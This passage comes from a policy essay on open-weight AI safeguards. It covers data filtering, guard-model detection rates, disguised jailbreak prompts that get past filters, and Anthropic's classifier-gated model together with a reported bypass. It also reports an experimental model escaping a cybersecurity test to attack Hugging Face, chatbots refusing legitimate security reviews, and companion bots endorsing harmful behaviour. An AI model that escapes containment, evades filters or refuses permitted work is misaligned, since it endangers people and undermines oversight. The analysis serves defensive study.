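These estimates come from small models that weren't trained for conversation and were weaker than other open models of their size. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need more thorough filtering. If they do, the few documents a filter misses could matter more in the most capable models.

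### What data filtering misses

Filtering has worked less well against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. In 2025, two other teams removed toxic and other harmful material from training data and found that some of their models became easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not consistently make one team's models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

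They suspect that the difference depends on how much a model has to know. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, and a model that wasn't trained on that part can't easily work the knowledge out, but a model can produce insults without any precise knowledge. If they are right, leaving data out of training offers little protection against hateful or abusive text, and deployers will still need refusals and filters.

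Narrow filtering may not be enough, even for scientific knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out a whole scientific or engineering field seems to give durable protection, while filtering out a niche topic does not. So the developer may have to leave out a lot of useful knowledge to exclude a small amount of dangerous knowledge.

According to Casper and colleagues, a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues found that filtering gpt-oss's training data was ineffective. This doesn't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the result may depend on how a developer filters the data. Developers often omit from their model cards how much data they removed, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filtered too lightly or the method works less well on a stronger model.

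### Moonshot's attempt to limit hacking

Computer security is an especially difficult subject to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Someone repairing a flaw has to understand how an intruder could use it. Bengio also says filtering is commercially difficult because customers value the same coding ability that makes a model useful for cyberattacks.

Moonshot tried to remove some of this ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. On the company's blog, Kimi describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security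 material in the general training data and to security tasks in the model's reinforcement learning. It removed both before the release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to find a way to run code of its choice on the target. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81%. K3 scored 33.3% on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

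The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still scored almost 48 percentage points higher than K3. Without the filtering, it would have scored 57 points higher, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

Moonshot likely achieved less than O'Brien and colleagues for two reasons. It cut data in the later stages of training, while they filtered from the start, and writing an exploit draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to preserve.

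Moonshot had a limited aim. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, quotes the company as wanting to avoid releasing weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability. Moonshot also argues that open models help more organisations check their own software. By its own figures, the filtering moved K3.1 Pro from above to below DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

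Independent tests show how much ability remained. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new cyber ranges, which are practice networks for testing attacks. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026, making it the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. The result is consistent with Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro is at least three months behind the best closed models, but a delay of a few months gives only modest protection because nobody can recall the weights after release.

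Moonshot's figures describe the model as released. Fine-tuning it on security material might restore some of the lost skill, and such material is much easier to find than expert writing on dangerous pathogens. Security researchers routinely publish the details of flaws after companies have fixed them.

### How far the objection succeeds

The objection is largely right about refusals. Removing them takes more work than removing a filter, but the work is modest, and one person can do it and share the result with everyone else. The extra work mostly affects people who act on impulse or don't know where to find a copy without refusals.

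Leaving knowledge out of a model does add protection, because anyone who holds the weights has to obtain that knowledge before they can add it. This protection is strongest when the knowledge is specialised, scarce and separable from what honest users need. The biology in *Deep Ignorance* came close to meeting those conditions, but Moonshot's security data did not.

Sharing could weaken this protection as well. If one well-funded group paid for the data and published a retrained model, everyone else could get the missing knowledge by downloading it. Hugging Face would then have a stronger reason to act quickly than it has with models that have only lost their refusals. Anyone with modest skills can replace those, but few could replace a model that took tens of thousands of dollars and a team of experts to make.

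## What safeguards do for a deployer who runs them

A company that wants to protect its customers needs a filter that works on the messages in its own app. The company behind the language app wants its filter to catch accidents, such as the model answering a distressed learner's question about overdoses, or following instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page it reads for a user. It also wants the filter to stop fraudsters who write scam messages in the app and can't run the model themselves.

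Safeguards catch accidents more easily than deliberate misuse, mainly because a fraudster will probably keep rewording a blocked question until it gets through, while a learner who never wanted dangerous advice won't.

### How much guard models catch

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 filters from 17 developers for accuracy, delay and cost. None of the three researchers sells a guard model. The prompt set has 100 harmful examples in each of eleven categories, from hate speech to weapons of mass destruction, plus 300 innocent ones. It leaves out borderline cases, so a filter only has to recognise plain requests. A second set, for output filters, has 1,000 harmful answers and 300 innocent ones.

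The table gives their results for four guard models that anyone can download. The costs are scaled up from what the researchers paid to check 1,400 prompts one at a time.

| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | Innocent prompts flagged | Harmful answers caught | Delay per prompt | Cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.19 s | about $130 |
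| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.51 s | about $80 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 0.29 s | about $50 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.03 s | about $20 |

A deployer who picks the wrong guard model gets little protection. The smallest of the three ShieldGemma models missed more than four-fifths of the harmful prompts, including every one about hacking or invading someone's privacy. It flagged no innocent prompts, but this is weak evidence that it can tell them from harmful ones, because it flagged so few prompts of any kind.

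Catch rates also vary by category, which an average doesn't show. Llama Guard 4 caught 86% of the hacking requests but only half of those in the category that covers scams and manipulation, so the fraudster would have an even chance of getting past it without any trickery. gpt-oss-safeguard caught about 91% of the same requests. On self-harm, Llama Guard 4 caught 64% of the prompts and 89% of the harmful answers, which is another reason to check answers in an app that distressed people may use.

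How much a safeguard catches also depends on its settings. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", and messages with that label count as blocked in the table. If the deployer lets them through, the share of harmful prompts caught drops from 94.9% to 82.3%.

Llama Guard 4 also trails Qwen3Guard in two other comparisons. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 caught 52.5% of harmful answers across several public tests, against 82.4% for a smaller Qwen3Guard. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) ranks fifteen guards and puts Llama Guard 4 below even the older Llama Guard 3. Both papers introduce their own guards, but their authors have no obvious reason to favour one rival over another. Llama Guard 4's detection rate for harmful answers is 30 percentage points lower in *RealGuard* than in *BELLS-O*, so a rate measured on one set of examples is a poor guide to the rate on another.

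gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to score because it applies whatever policy the deployer writes. OpenAI supplies no default policy, so the team behind *AprielGuard* (2025) had to write one before testing it. Any result therefore measures the policy along with the model. Waibl and colleagues found how much wording can matter when they used general-purpose models as filters. Replacing a one-line instruction with a longer one cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 94% to 86%, but it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's by ten points. A deployer can't assume that a more careful policy will work better, and has to try it out.

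OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Its user guide says the model is slightly less accurate when it applies several policies at once. An app that screens for scams, self-harm and hate speech may therefore do better with three separate checks, which take three times the computing.

The cost of running a safeguard is trivial for most companies. Processing prompts in batches cut Qwen3Guard's cost to about $4 per million prompts. A half-second delay is more noticeable, particularly if the app checks both the message and the reply. OpenAI sometimes shows users an answer while its safety model is still checking it, and intervenes afterwards if necessary. This is more suitable for a rude joke than for an answer about overdoses, which could do harm before OpenAI intervenes.

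These figures provide little evidence of how well guards work across languages. Waibl and colleagues treat translation into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic as a way of attacking a filter, because models are weaker in those languages. They left out translations into widely used languages. *AprielGuard* describes Qwen3Guard as multilingual, but a language app whose learners write in Polish or Vietnamese would need to test a guard on those learners' messages.

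### A million messages a day

Suppose the app handles a million messages a day and one in a thousand is harmful, though that share will differ a great deal between a homework helper and an adult role-play site. At the rates Waibl and colleagues measured on prompts, Llama Guard 4 would catch 704 of the 1,000 harmful messages and miss 296. It would also flag 2% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or nearly 20,000.

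Most blocked users would therefore have done nothing wrong. If p is the share of messages that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If 0.1% of messages are harmful, and a filter blocks 70.4% of those and 2% of harmless messages, about 3.4% of its blocks are correct. If 1% of messages were harmful, about 26% of the same filter's blocks would be correct.

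The app's response to a flag should reflect this. Showing a helpline number to someone who didn't need it does little harm, but closing accounts after a single flag would mostly punish innocent people.

gpt-oss-safeguard would miss 110 harmful messages a day instead of 296. How many innocent ones it would block is uncertain, even though it flagged none in the test, because 300 innocent prompts are too few to detect a rare error. Waibl and colleagues give a 95% interval that reaches 1.3%, which for this app would mean up to 13,000 wrongly blocked messages a day. To show with similar confidence that the number is below 100 a day, a tester would need roughly 30,000 innocent messages without a false alarm. An app of this size has that many within an hour, so it could run the filter silently on its own traffic for a while before letting it block anything.

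In real use, safeguards are likely to miss a larger share of harmful requests and block a larger share of harmless ones than they did in testing, because Waibl and colleagues tested only clear cases. Real users also make less clear requests, such as asking whether two medicines are safe together or wanting help with a murder scene in a novel.

A second filter can reduce false alarms but add misses. If gpt-oss-safeguard reviewed only what Llama Guard 4 had flagged, it would read about 21,000 messages a day instead of a million and would clear many of the innocent ones. But a harmful message would be caught only if both filters flagged it. If their errors were unrelated, the pair would catch 0.704 × 0.89, or about 63%, of harmful messages. This is why the small classifiers in OpenAI's own two-stage system err toward flagging too much.

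Checking both the message and the reply can stop more harm than checking only one, since either check can block it. Llama Guard 4 misses about 30% of harmful prompts and 18% of harmful answers, so if the errors were unrelated, only about 5% would get past both checks. The errors probably are related, because the guard is weak on scams at both stages, missing 50% of the requests and 47% of the answers. Between about 24% and 47% of scams would get past both checks, depending on how much the misses overlap.

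### Users who try again

A detection rate of 89% protects well against accidents but rather poorly against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, a person who tried ten versions of a request would succeed at least once about 69% of the time (1 − 0.89¹⁰). At Llama Guard 4's detection rate of 70.4%, that rises to about 97%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter may detect the topic every time.

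The deployer can reduce this risk further by closing accounts after repeated blocked attempts. If the limit were three, the same person would have about a 30% chance of succeeding before losing his account, assuming he couldn't easily open another. Someone would need to review flagged accounts before closing them, since so many single flags are mistakes.

People who mean harm also disguise their requests. Waibl and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts in thousands of ways, such as spelling words with numbers, burying the request among innocent questions, or wrapping it in a story. They tested general-purpose models and specialised jailbreak detectors on these prompts, but not ordinary guards such as Llama Guard. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught about 52% of the attacks and flagged about 31% of innocent requests in the same disguises. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, used as a filter,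 caught 88% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 15% of the innocent requests. Almost all the filters did poorly when the text was drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters, and half caught less than 12% of those prompts.

False alarms on disguised requests matter less than false alarms on ordinary messages, because few customers ask for a recipe in the style of a jailbreak, and a company might be content to block those who do. But a high detection rate can also be a sign that a filter flags too much. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught 95% of the disguised attacks, but it also flagged 82% of the disguised innocent requests and a fifth of everyday innocent prompts. At that last rate, the app with a million messages a day would wrongly block about 200,000 of them.

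Specialised tools did better against planted instructions. A downloadable detector called PIGuard caught 92% of them and flagged 0.3% of harmless text, while Prompt Guard 2 caught about 58%. Waibl and colleagues used collections of short texts and did not test agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account.

A deployer running an agent can also limit the damage from planted instructions that go undetected. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, quoted by Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, stresses the permissions an agent receives and the use of sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. If the language app's model can read web pages but can't send messages or see other customers' data, a planted instruction can do little damage even if it isn't recognised as an attack.

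### What a single message doesn't reveal

Some harms can't be seen in any single message. A fraudster can ask the language app to translate a compliment on Monday, an apology for a missed call on Wednesday and a story about a frozen bank account on Friday. Each request is an ordinary use of the app. Only someone who reads them together, and perhaps notices that he has sent the same three messages to forty people, would recognize a romance scam.

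A deployer can have a guard check whole conversations instead of single messages. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard can classify both. But longer texts take more compute to check, and a user can spread a harmful task over several conversations or accounts. Detecting that requires records, which a company won't have if it promises to keep no messages. Waibl and colleagues did not test attacks spread over several messages, so their detection rates don't apply to such attacks.

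Other harms depend on who is asking. A nurse and a suicidal patient can type the same question about a dose, and an answer that is fine for an adult may be wrong for a fourteen-year-old. A better classifier doesn't solve this, because the message doesn't show who sent it. The deployer has to check users' ages or professions separately, or apply one rule to everyone and accept that it will be too strict for some users and too lax for others.

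### One model with and without its filters

A closed model provides the clearest evidence of how much system-level safeguards can do. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity classifiers, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

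When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. In early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on hacking tasks with flagged requests blocked outright, the classifiers kept it from making any progress.

Since the weights were the same, the difference on those tasks comes from the software around the model. The tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers, but Anthropic cites more than 1,000 hours of work by outside testers competing for rewards, none of whom found a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first session. Anthropic thinks preventing all such jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them on a large scale.

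Much of that plan depends on holding the weights. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic from customers who reach the models through other companies, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It also decides what each user may do. For example, it planned to select biologists, after finding out who they were, to receive a version without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cybersecurity ones.

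Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July. If the weights had been public, neither the shutdown nor the new classifier would have affected existing copies.

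The protection made the model less useful to ordinary users. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", so that an attacker who fools the classifier slightly still gets nothing dangerous. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and the new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging work. At launch, Fable 5 refused to handle almost all biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%, but that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research.

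Anthropic also tried a hidden filter that limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, Anthropic made the limit visible and apologised. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", whereas hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Developers who publish a guard model can't hide it in this way.

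A company that runs an open-weight model can copy much of Anthropic's approach by keeping records, closing accounts, sending risky questions to a weaker model and giving trusted customers more freedom. But it can't stop others from getting the model and running it without these safeguards. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights along with the classifiers, anyone could have left out the classifiers and had Mythos 5's hacking ability that same day.

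Even a closed model's filters keep an ability from the public only while people can't get it elsewhere. In early November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that roughly matched Mythos 5 in the AI Security Institute's tests. By then, the classifiers on Fable 5 had kept hacking skill of roughly that level from the general public for about five months. That gave defenders time to repair software, which may have been very valuable.

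Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. That is broadly right for closed models, but with open weights it also depends on every deployer and on whether an attacker needs a deployer. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, does not think the company's safeguards are ready for what comes next. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety measures could keep up.

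### Renting a model from a host

A customer who rents an open-weight model is in much the same position as a Fable 5 user, because the host decides which filters run. The host can therefore protect many small apps at once, including those whose owners never thought about safety. It can also rent out the guard model itself. Waibl and colleagues used both Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard through an API, so a small company doesn't need its own graphics processors to use either.

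Not all hosts use this power. Replicate lets API customers turn off its image checker, so someone who wants no filter can run a model on the company's hardware without one and still comply with the terms of service.

The share of open-weight use that runs through hosts is hard to establish because there are no usage records for private copies. Hall cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers buy access to many models. In August 2026, seven of OpenRouter's ten most-used models, by amount of text processed, were Chinese and open-weight. Hosted use is evidently large, at least among OpenRouter's customers, but the ranking excludes everyone who runs a model at home or on a company's own servers.

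Many people rent access to large models because they lack the hardware to run them. According to the blog rentierdigital, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, has roughly 753 billion parameters. If it were compressed as tightly as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it would take up about 390 gibibytes, more than six times as much as that model and more than any ordinary laptop can hold. A commenter on Hugging Face's website says that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers can hold it, which is plausible, since they have 512 gigabytes of memory between them. So the largest models are out of reach for a teenager acting on impulse, but not for a small business or a criminal group with some money. Smaller models need much less memory, and they keep improving.

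A blocked customer can also try another host, which takes far less effort than buying computers to run the model. If nine in ten hosts filtered requests for fake nudes, they might stop many casual users but few determined ones.

How much a safeguard slows an attacker depends on which other models the attacker can use. Anthropic wrote in its account of the Amazon report that several weaker models it tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration attack. Blocking Fable 5 from doing so would barely have slowed an attacker who knew about Kimi. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks therefore measures how far a bypass takes someone beyond tools that are already widely available.

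This is evidence that blocked users could move, but it doesn't show how many do. The documented moves are by people with lawful purposes, who have no reason to hide that they moved.

### Defenders turned away

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's computer systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it first tried to use leading commercial models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. This meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

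At the time, Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack. Hall reports that it was an experimental OpenAI model that had broken out of a cybersecurity test. Filters restricted the people cleaning up after the attack but not the model that carried it out.

Politicians and companies drew broad conclusions from this. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security", and argued that the United States only becomes less competitive when its models are limited on tasks that Chinese models perform. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told Fortune (2026) that leading companies' closed models are dangerous to rely on during an attack. Hugging Face was more careful in its written disclosure, where it wrote that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures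 on hosted models".

Hugging Face lost some time at a bad moment, but it had the staff and hardware to find another way. A hospital under attack might have neither. But a filter that let through anyone claiming to respond to an incident would also let through attackers who lied about it. Providers can instead identify defenders before an emergency, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, or defenders can have another model ready. Hugging Face recommends that defenders vet a capable model they can run themselves, which also keeps stolen passwords and attack data on their own systems.

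Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Coursera, describes a similar experience that didn't involve an emergency in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to look for security flaws in OpenWorker, an AI agent it had just released. One model stopped partway, and the other proposed handing the job to a weaker model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

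Refusing to help people find flaws in their own code has a security benefit, although it may be small. Ng says he can't think of one, but OpenWorker is open source, so an attacker looking for a way into its users' computers can submit the same code with the same request, and the filter can't distinguish the attacker from OpenWorker's developers. Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how much worse the attacker's other options are, and Ng's team immediately found two good ones.

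Trusted access helps only the people who qualify. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Those academics have a strong reason to use open models, as do small firms that can't wait for approval.

A deployer can fit an opt-in safeguard to the people it serves. For example, a security company could run an open-weight model without a hacking filter for its own analysts and keep the filter on in the product it sells to the public. It could also restrict the unfiltered version to vetted staff and record what they do with it. A distant provider that sees only the text of a request would find it hard to tell the analysts from the public.

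## Deployers who leave safeguards off without meaning harm

Getting careless deployers to run a filter can prevent more harm than improving the filter, but what would persuade them depends on why they don't run one now.

### Reasons for leaving a filter off

Some deployers don't know the filters exist. A student who copies the sample code from Llama 4's model card gets a working chatbot without coming across Llama Guard. Others lose protection without realizing it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. These deployers never decided against a filter, so most would probably keep one that came with the software and was switched on by default.

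Other deployers know about filters and find them too expensive or too strict. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared several commercial filters in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* and concluded that stronger security often makes a product less usable. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of those filters, though this conclusion does little to promote filters. A deployer may lose a customer when a filter blocks a harmless request, but may lose nothing when a dangerous one gets through. Fewer mistakes or editable rules are more likely to change a deployer's mind than another warning.

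Other deployers make money from what a filter would stop. They don't gain from the harm itself, but preventing it would reduce their income. Companion apps, which sell simulated friendship or romance, are the obvious example. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a count of 16 such apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. It examines five popular ones and reports manipulative design, game-like rewards and erotic content. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a bill on these apps, describes a Stanford study in which chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Users trusted the flattering chatbots more and wanted to keep using them. A free filter does not change the deployer's incentive to leave it off, but a fine or removal from an app store might.

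*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared companion apps with general chatbots by simulating people in a suicidal crisis. When a simulated 68-year-old widow had gone from thinking about suicide to planning it, the companion apps averaged 29.2 red-flagged behaviours per trial and the general chatbots averaged 7.7. The companions tested were Replika and three Character.AI characters. One of the characters was a bully and scored 33.4, but the other three companions still averaged about 27.8. The test can't show whether the companies ran weak filters or none, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the profit motive.

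### What scans of open servers found

Researchers can count some careless deployers because they have left their servers open to the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to everyone. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries, found over 293 days of scanning. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne did the work with Censys, which maps machines connected to the internet.

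Far fewer were running at any one time. Over a third of the servers appeared only once, while about 23,000 accounted for roughly three-quarters of all sightings. Nearly half could call tools, so the model could run code or operate other software. On those servers, a stranger may be able to do more than generate text at the owner's expense.

SentinelLABS describes these servers as operating outside the guardrails that commercial platforms provide, but the scan did not measure how many deployers ran a guard model. A filter in the app doesn't check requests sent directly to the model, so a scanner that sends them can't detect the filter and a stranger can bypass it. A deployer who uses such a filter but exposes the server by mistake therefore loses its protection against outsiders.

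The scan found at least 201 servers with standard "uncensored" instructions, which tell the model to drop its safeguards. That is about 0.1% of the total, though the true number is probably higher because many servers don't reveal their instructions. The owners of those 201 servers evidently knew about the safeguards and chose to do without them, but they could still be novelists or security testers who mean no harm.

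In March 2025, another security company, UpGuard (2025), found about 400 open servers running llama.cpp, a program similar to Ollama. On 117 of them, a debugging feature let anyone read recent prompts, though the program's documentation strongly advises against enabling it on live systems. UpGuard read these prompts without sending any of its own. Fifty servers showed a stock test question about physics and 44 showed nothing, so most of the owners seem to have been trying the software out.

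Three servers were running long erotic role-plays. UpGuard checked two of them every minute for a day and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios. Five of the scenarios involved fictional children. Llama Guard 4, an existing opt-in filter, has a category for child sexual exploitation, so it was at least meant to catch such material. But the scan can't show whether each server's owner wrote the scenarios, knew that users were writing them, or never looked, so it can't distinguish careless owners from those who wanted the material.

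Nobody seems to have published a count of how many apps or hosts run a guard model. Scans of open servers would give a poor estimate because they miss companies that put their models behind a login, and those companies are probably more careful than average. Researchers could send the same harmful requests to hundreds of apps, but a refusal might come from the model's own training rather than a filter. The most reliable way to find out may be to ask deployers and check their answers, as an auditor would.

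### Defaults, tools, licences and app stores

Switching safeguards on by default should work best for people who don't know the safeguards exist. Written warnings are much weaker, judging by the llama.cpp servers, nearly a third of which exposed the debugging feature. Defaults can also fail. Ollama servers are private by default, but the owners of 175,000 of them made them public. The scan can't show how often the default fails, because nobody knows how many other owners kept it.

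A few organisations could change the defaults for many deployers. SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three model families in every ranking it tried. If the developers of those models, or the makers of Ollama, supplied a filter that was turned on by default, it would reach people who will never read a safety guide.

The filter would have to fit on these deployers' machines. The most common models on the open Ollama servers have 8 to 14 billion parameters. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion, so adding it at the same level of compression would roughly double the memory needed. The small version of ShieldGemma fits more easily but missed most harmful prompts in Waibl and colleagues' tests. Renting a guard model solves the memory problem, but it sends users' messages to another company, and many people run a model themselves to avoid that. For these deployers, a small guard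 model that works well would be more useful than a cheaper large one.

A licence can require filters, as Black Forest Labs' does. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms have much effect, and point to reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. To enforce a licence, the developer has to find the breach and pay for a lawsuit, and it gains little from either. The terms probably affect larger companies most, because their lawyers read them.

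App stores have more practical power, because they can remove an app that breaks their rules. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to collect a user's age, and both operating systems and app stores to pass an age bracket to the app. A company that receives this signal can't later claim it didn't know the user's age range. But the signal often won't be available when someone opens a chatbot in a web browser.

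Liability gives a deployer a financial reason to use safeguards, whatever the defaults are. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers companies that deploy modified models, but that liability motivates only commercial actors and does nothing about non-commercial misuse. Liability also leaves a careful company unsure which safeguards it needs, because a court decides whether a missing filter made the product defective only after someone is hurt. A statute can set out in advance what the company must do.

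### California's companion-chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, does this for companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can't discuss sensitive subjects, and simple voice assistants. The law applies to any "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. It sets no minimum size for operators and doesn't require them to be based in California.

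The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the company advertises it. A language app could be covered if its tutor stores information about learners between lessons and chats with them about their lives, but probably isn't if the tutor corrects grammar and stores nothing from each lesson. The developer who published the weights is probably not an operator either, because a file of weights isn't a platform where people talk to a chatbot.

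An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Before letting the chatbot talk to anyone, it must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which it must maintain and publish details of. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must refer them to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. They must measure suicidal thoughts by "evidence-based methods", although the Daily Journal points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

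SB 243 now in effect requires operators to have some way of recognising messages from suicidal users, because they can't refer those users to a helpline otherwise. Operators can choose how to do this. The law doesn't mention guard models, but they are a ready-made option. An instruction to the main model might also work, though operators would find it harder to count the referrals.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. For a deployer who thinks only about money, the decision comes down to a short inequality. Running the filter pays if

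C + R < q × L

where C is the yearly cost of the filter, R is the revenue lost by running it, q is the yearly chance that leaving it out leads to a successful lawsuit, and L is the cost of losing. This assumes that the filter removes the legal risk entirely, which is generous to the filter.

For an app that checks a million messages a day with Llama Guard 4, at about $50 per million, C is about $18,000 a year. If losing in court would cost $300,000 and the filter drives no customers away, the filter pays for itself once the chance of losing a lawsuit exceeds about 6%. If the filter also drives away $200,000 of business, that figure rises to about 73%. A law with modest damages may therefore be enough to persuade a deployer who was put off by the cost of a filter, but far too weak to persuade one who profits from not having it. A deployer who has never heard of the filter or the law won't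 make this calculation, until perhaps an investor or a lawyer asks about it.

### Stricter duties in California and elsewhere

SB 243's rules for minors apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, so an operator can avoid them by not asking users' ages. California closed this gap with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children.

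From July 2027, operators that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot. By default, they must turn off its memory of past conversations and its push notifications, and limit children to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, using excessive flattery, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. A companion app may depend on these behaviors for its income. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If one intentional violation affected 1,000 children, the penalty could reach $15 million. Even with only a 2% chance of losing in court, the expected penalty would be $300,000, which would outweigh $200,000 of lost business.

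Adam's Law also has weaknesses. It deletes SB 243's rules for minors without delaying the deletion, so those rules seem to lapse in January 2027, six months before most of their replacements take effect. Independent audits start in 2029, but operators with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023* (2026), an analysis of a parallel bill, quotes a description of the market as several leading companies and "thousands of knockoffs". Most of these knockoffs will escape the audits, though they must meet the law's other duties. The American Innovators Network, a trade group, had argued that the bill imposed disproportionate costs on startups.

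By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Those in California, New York and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws most similar to California's differ mainly in who can enforce them.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
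| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Suicide protocol, disclosure that the chatbot is AI | Injured people |
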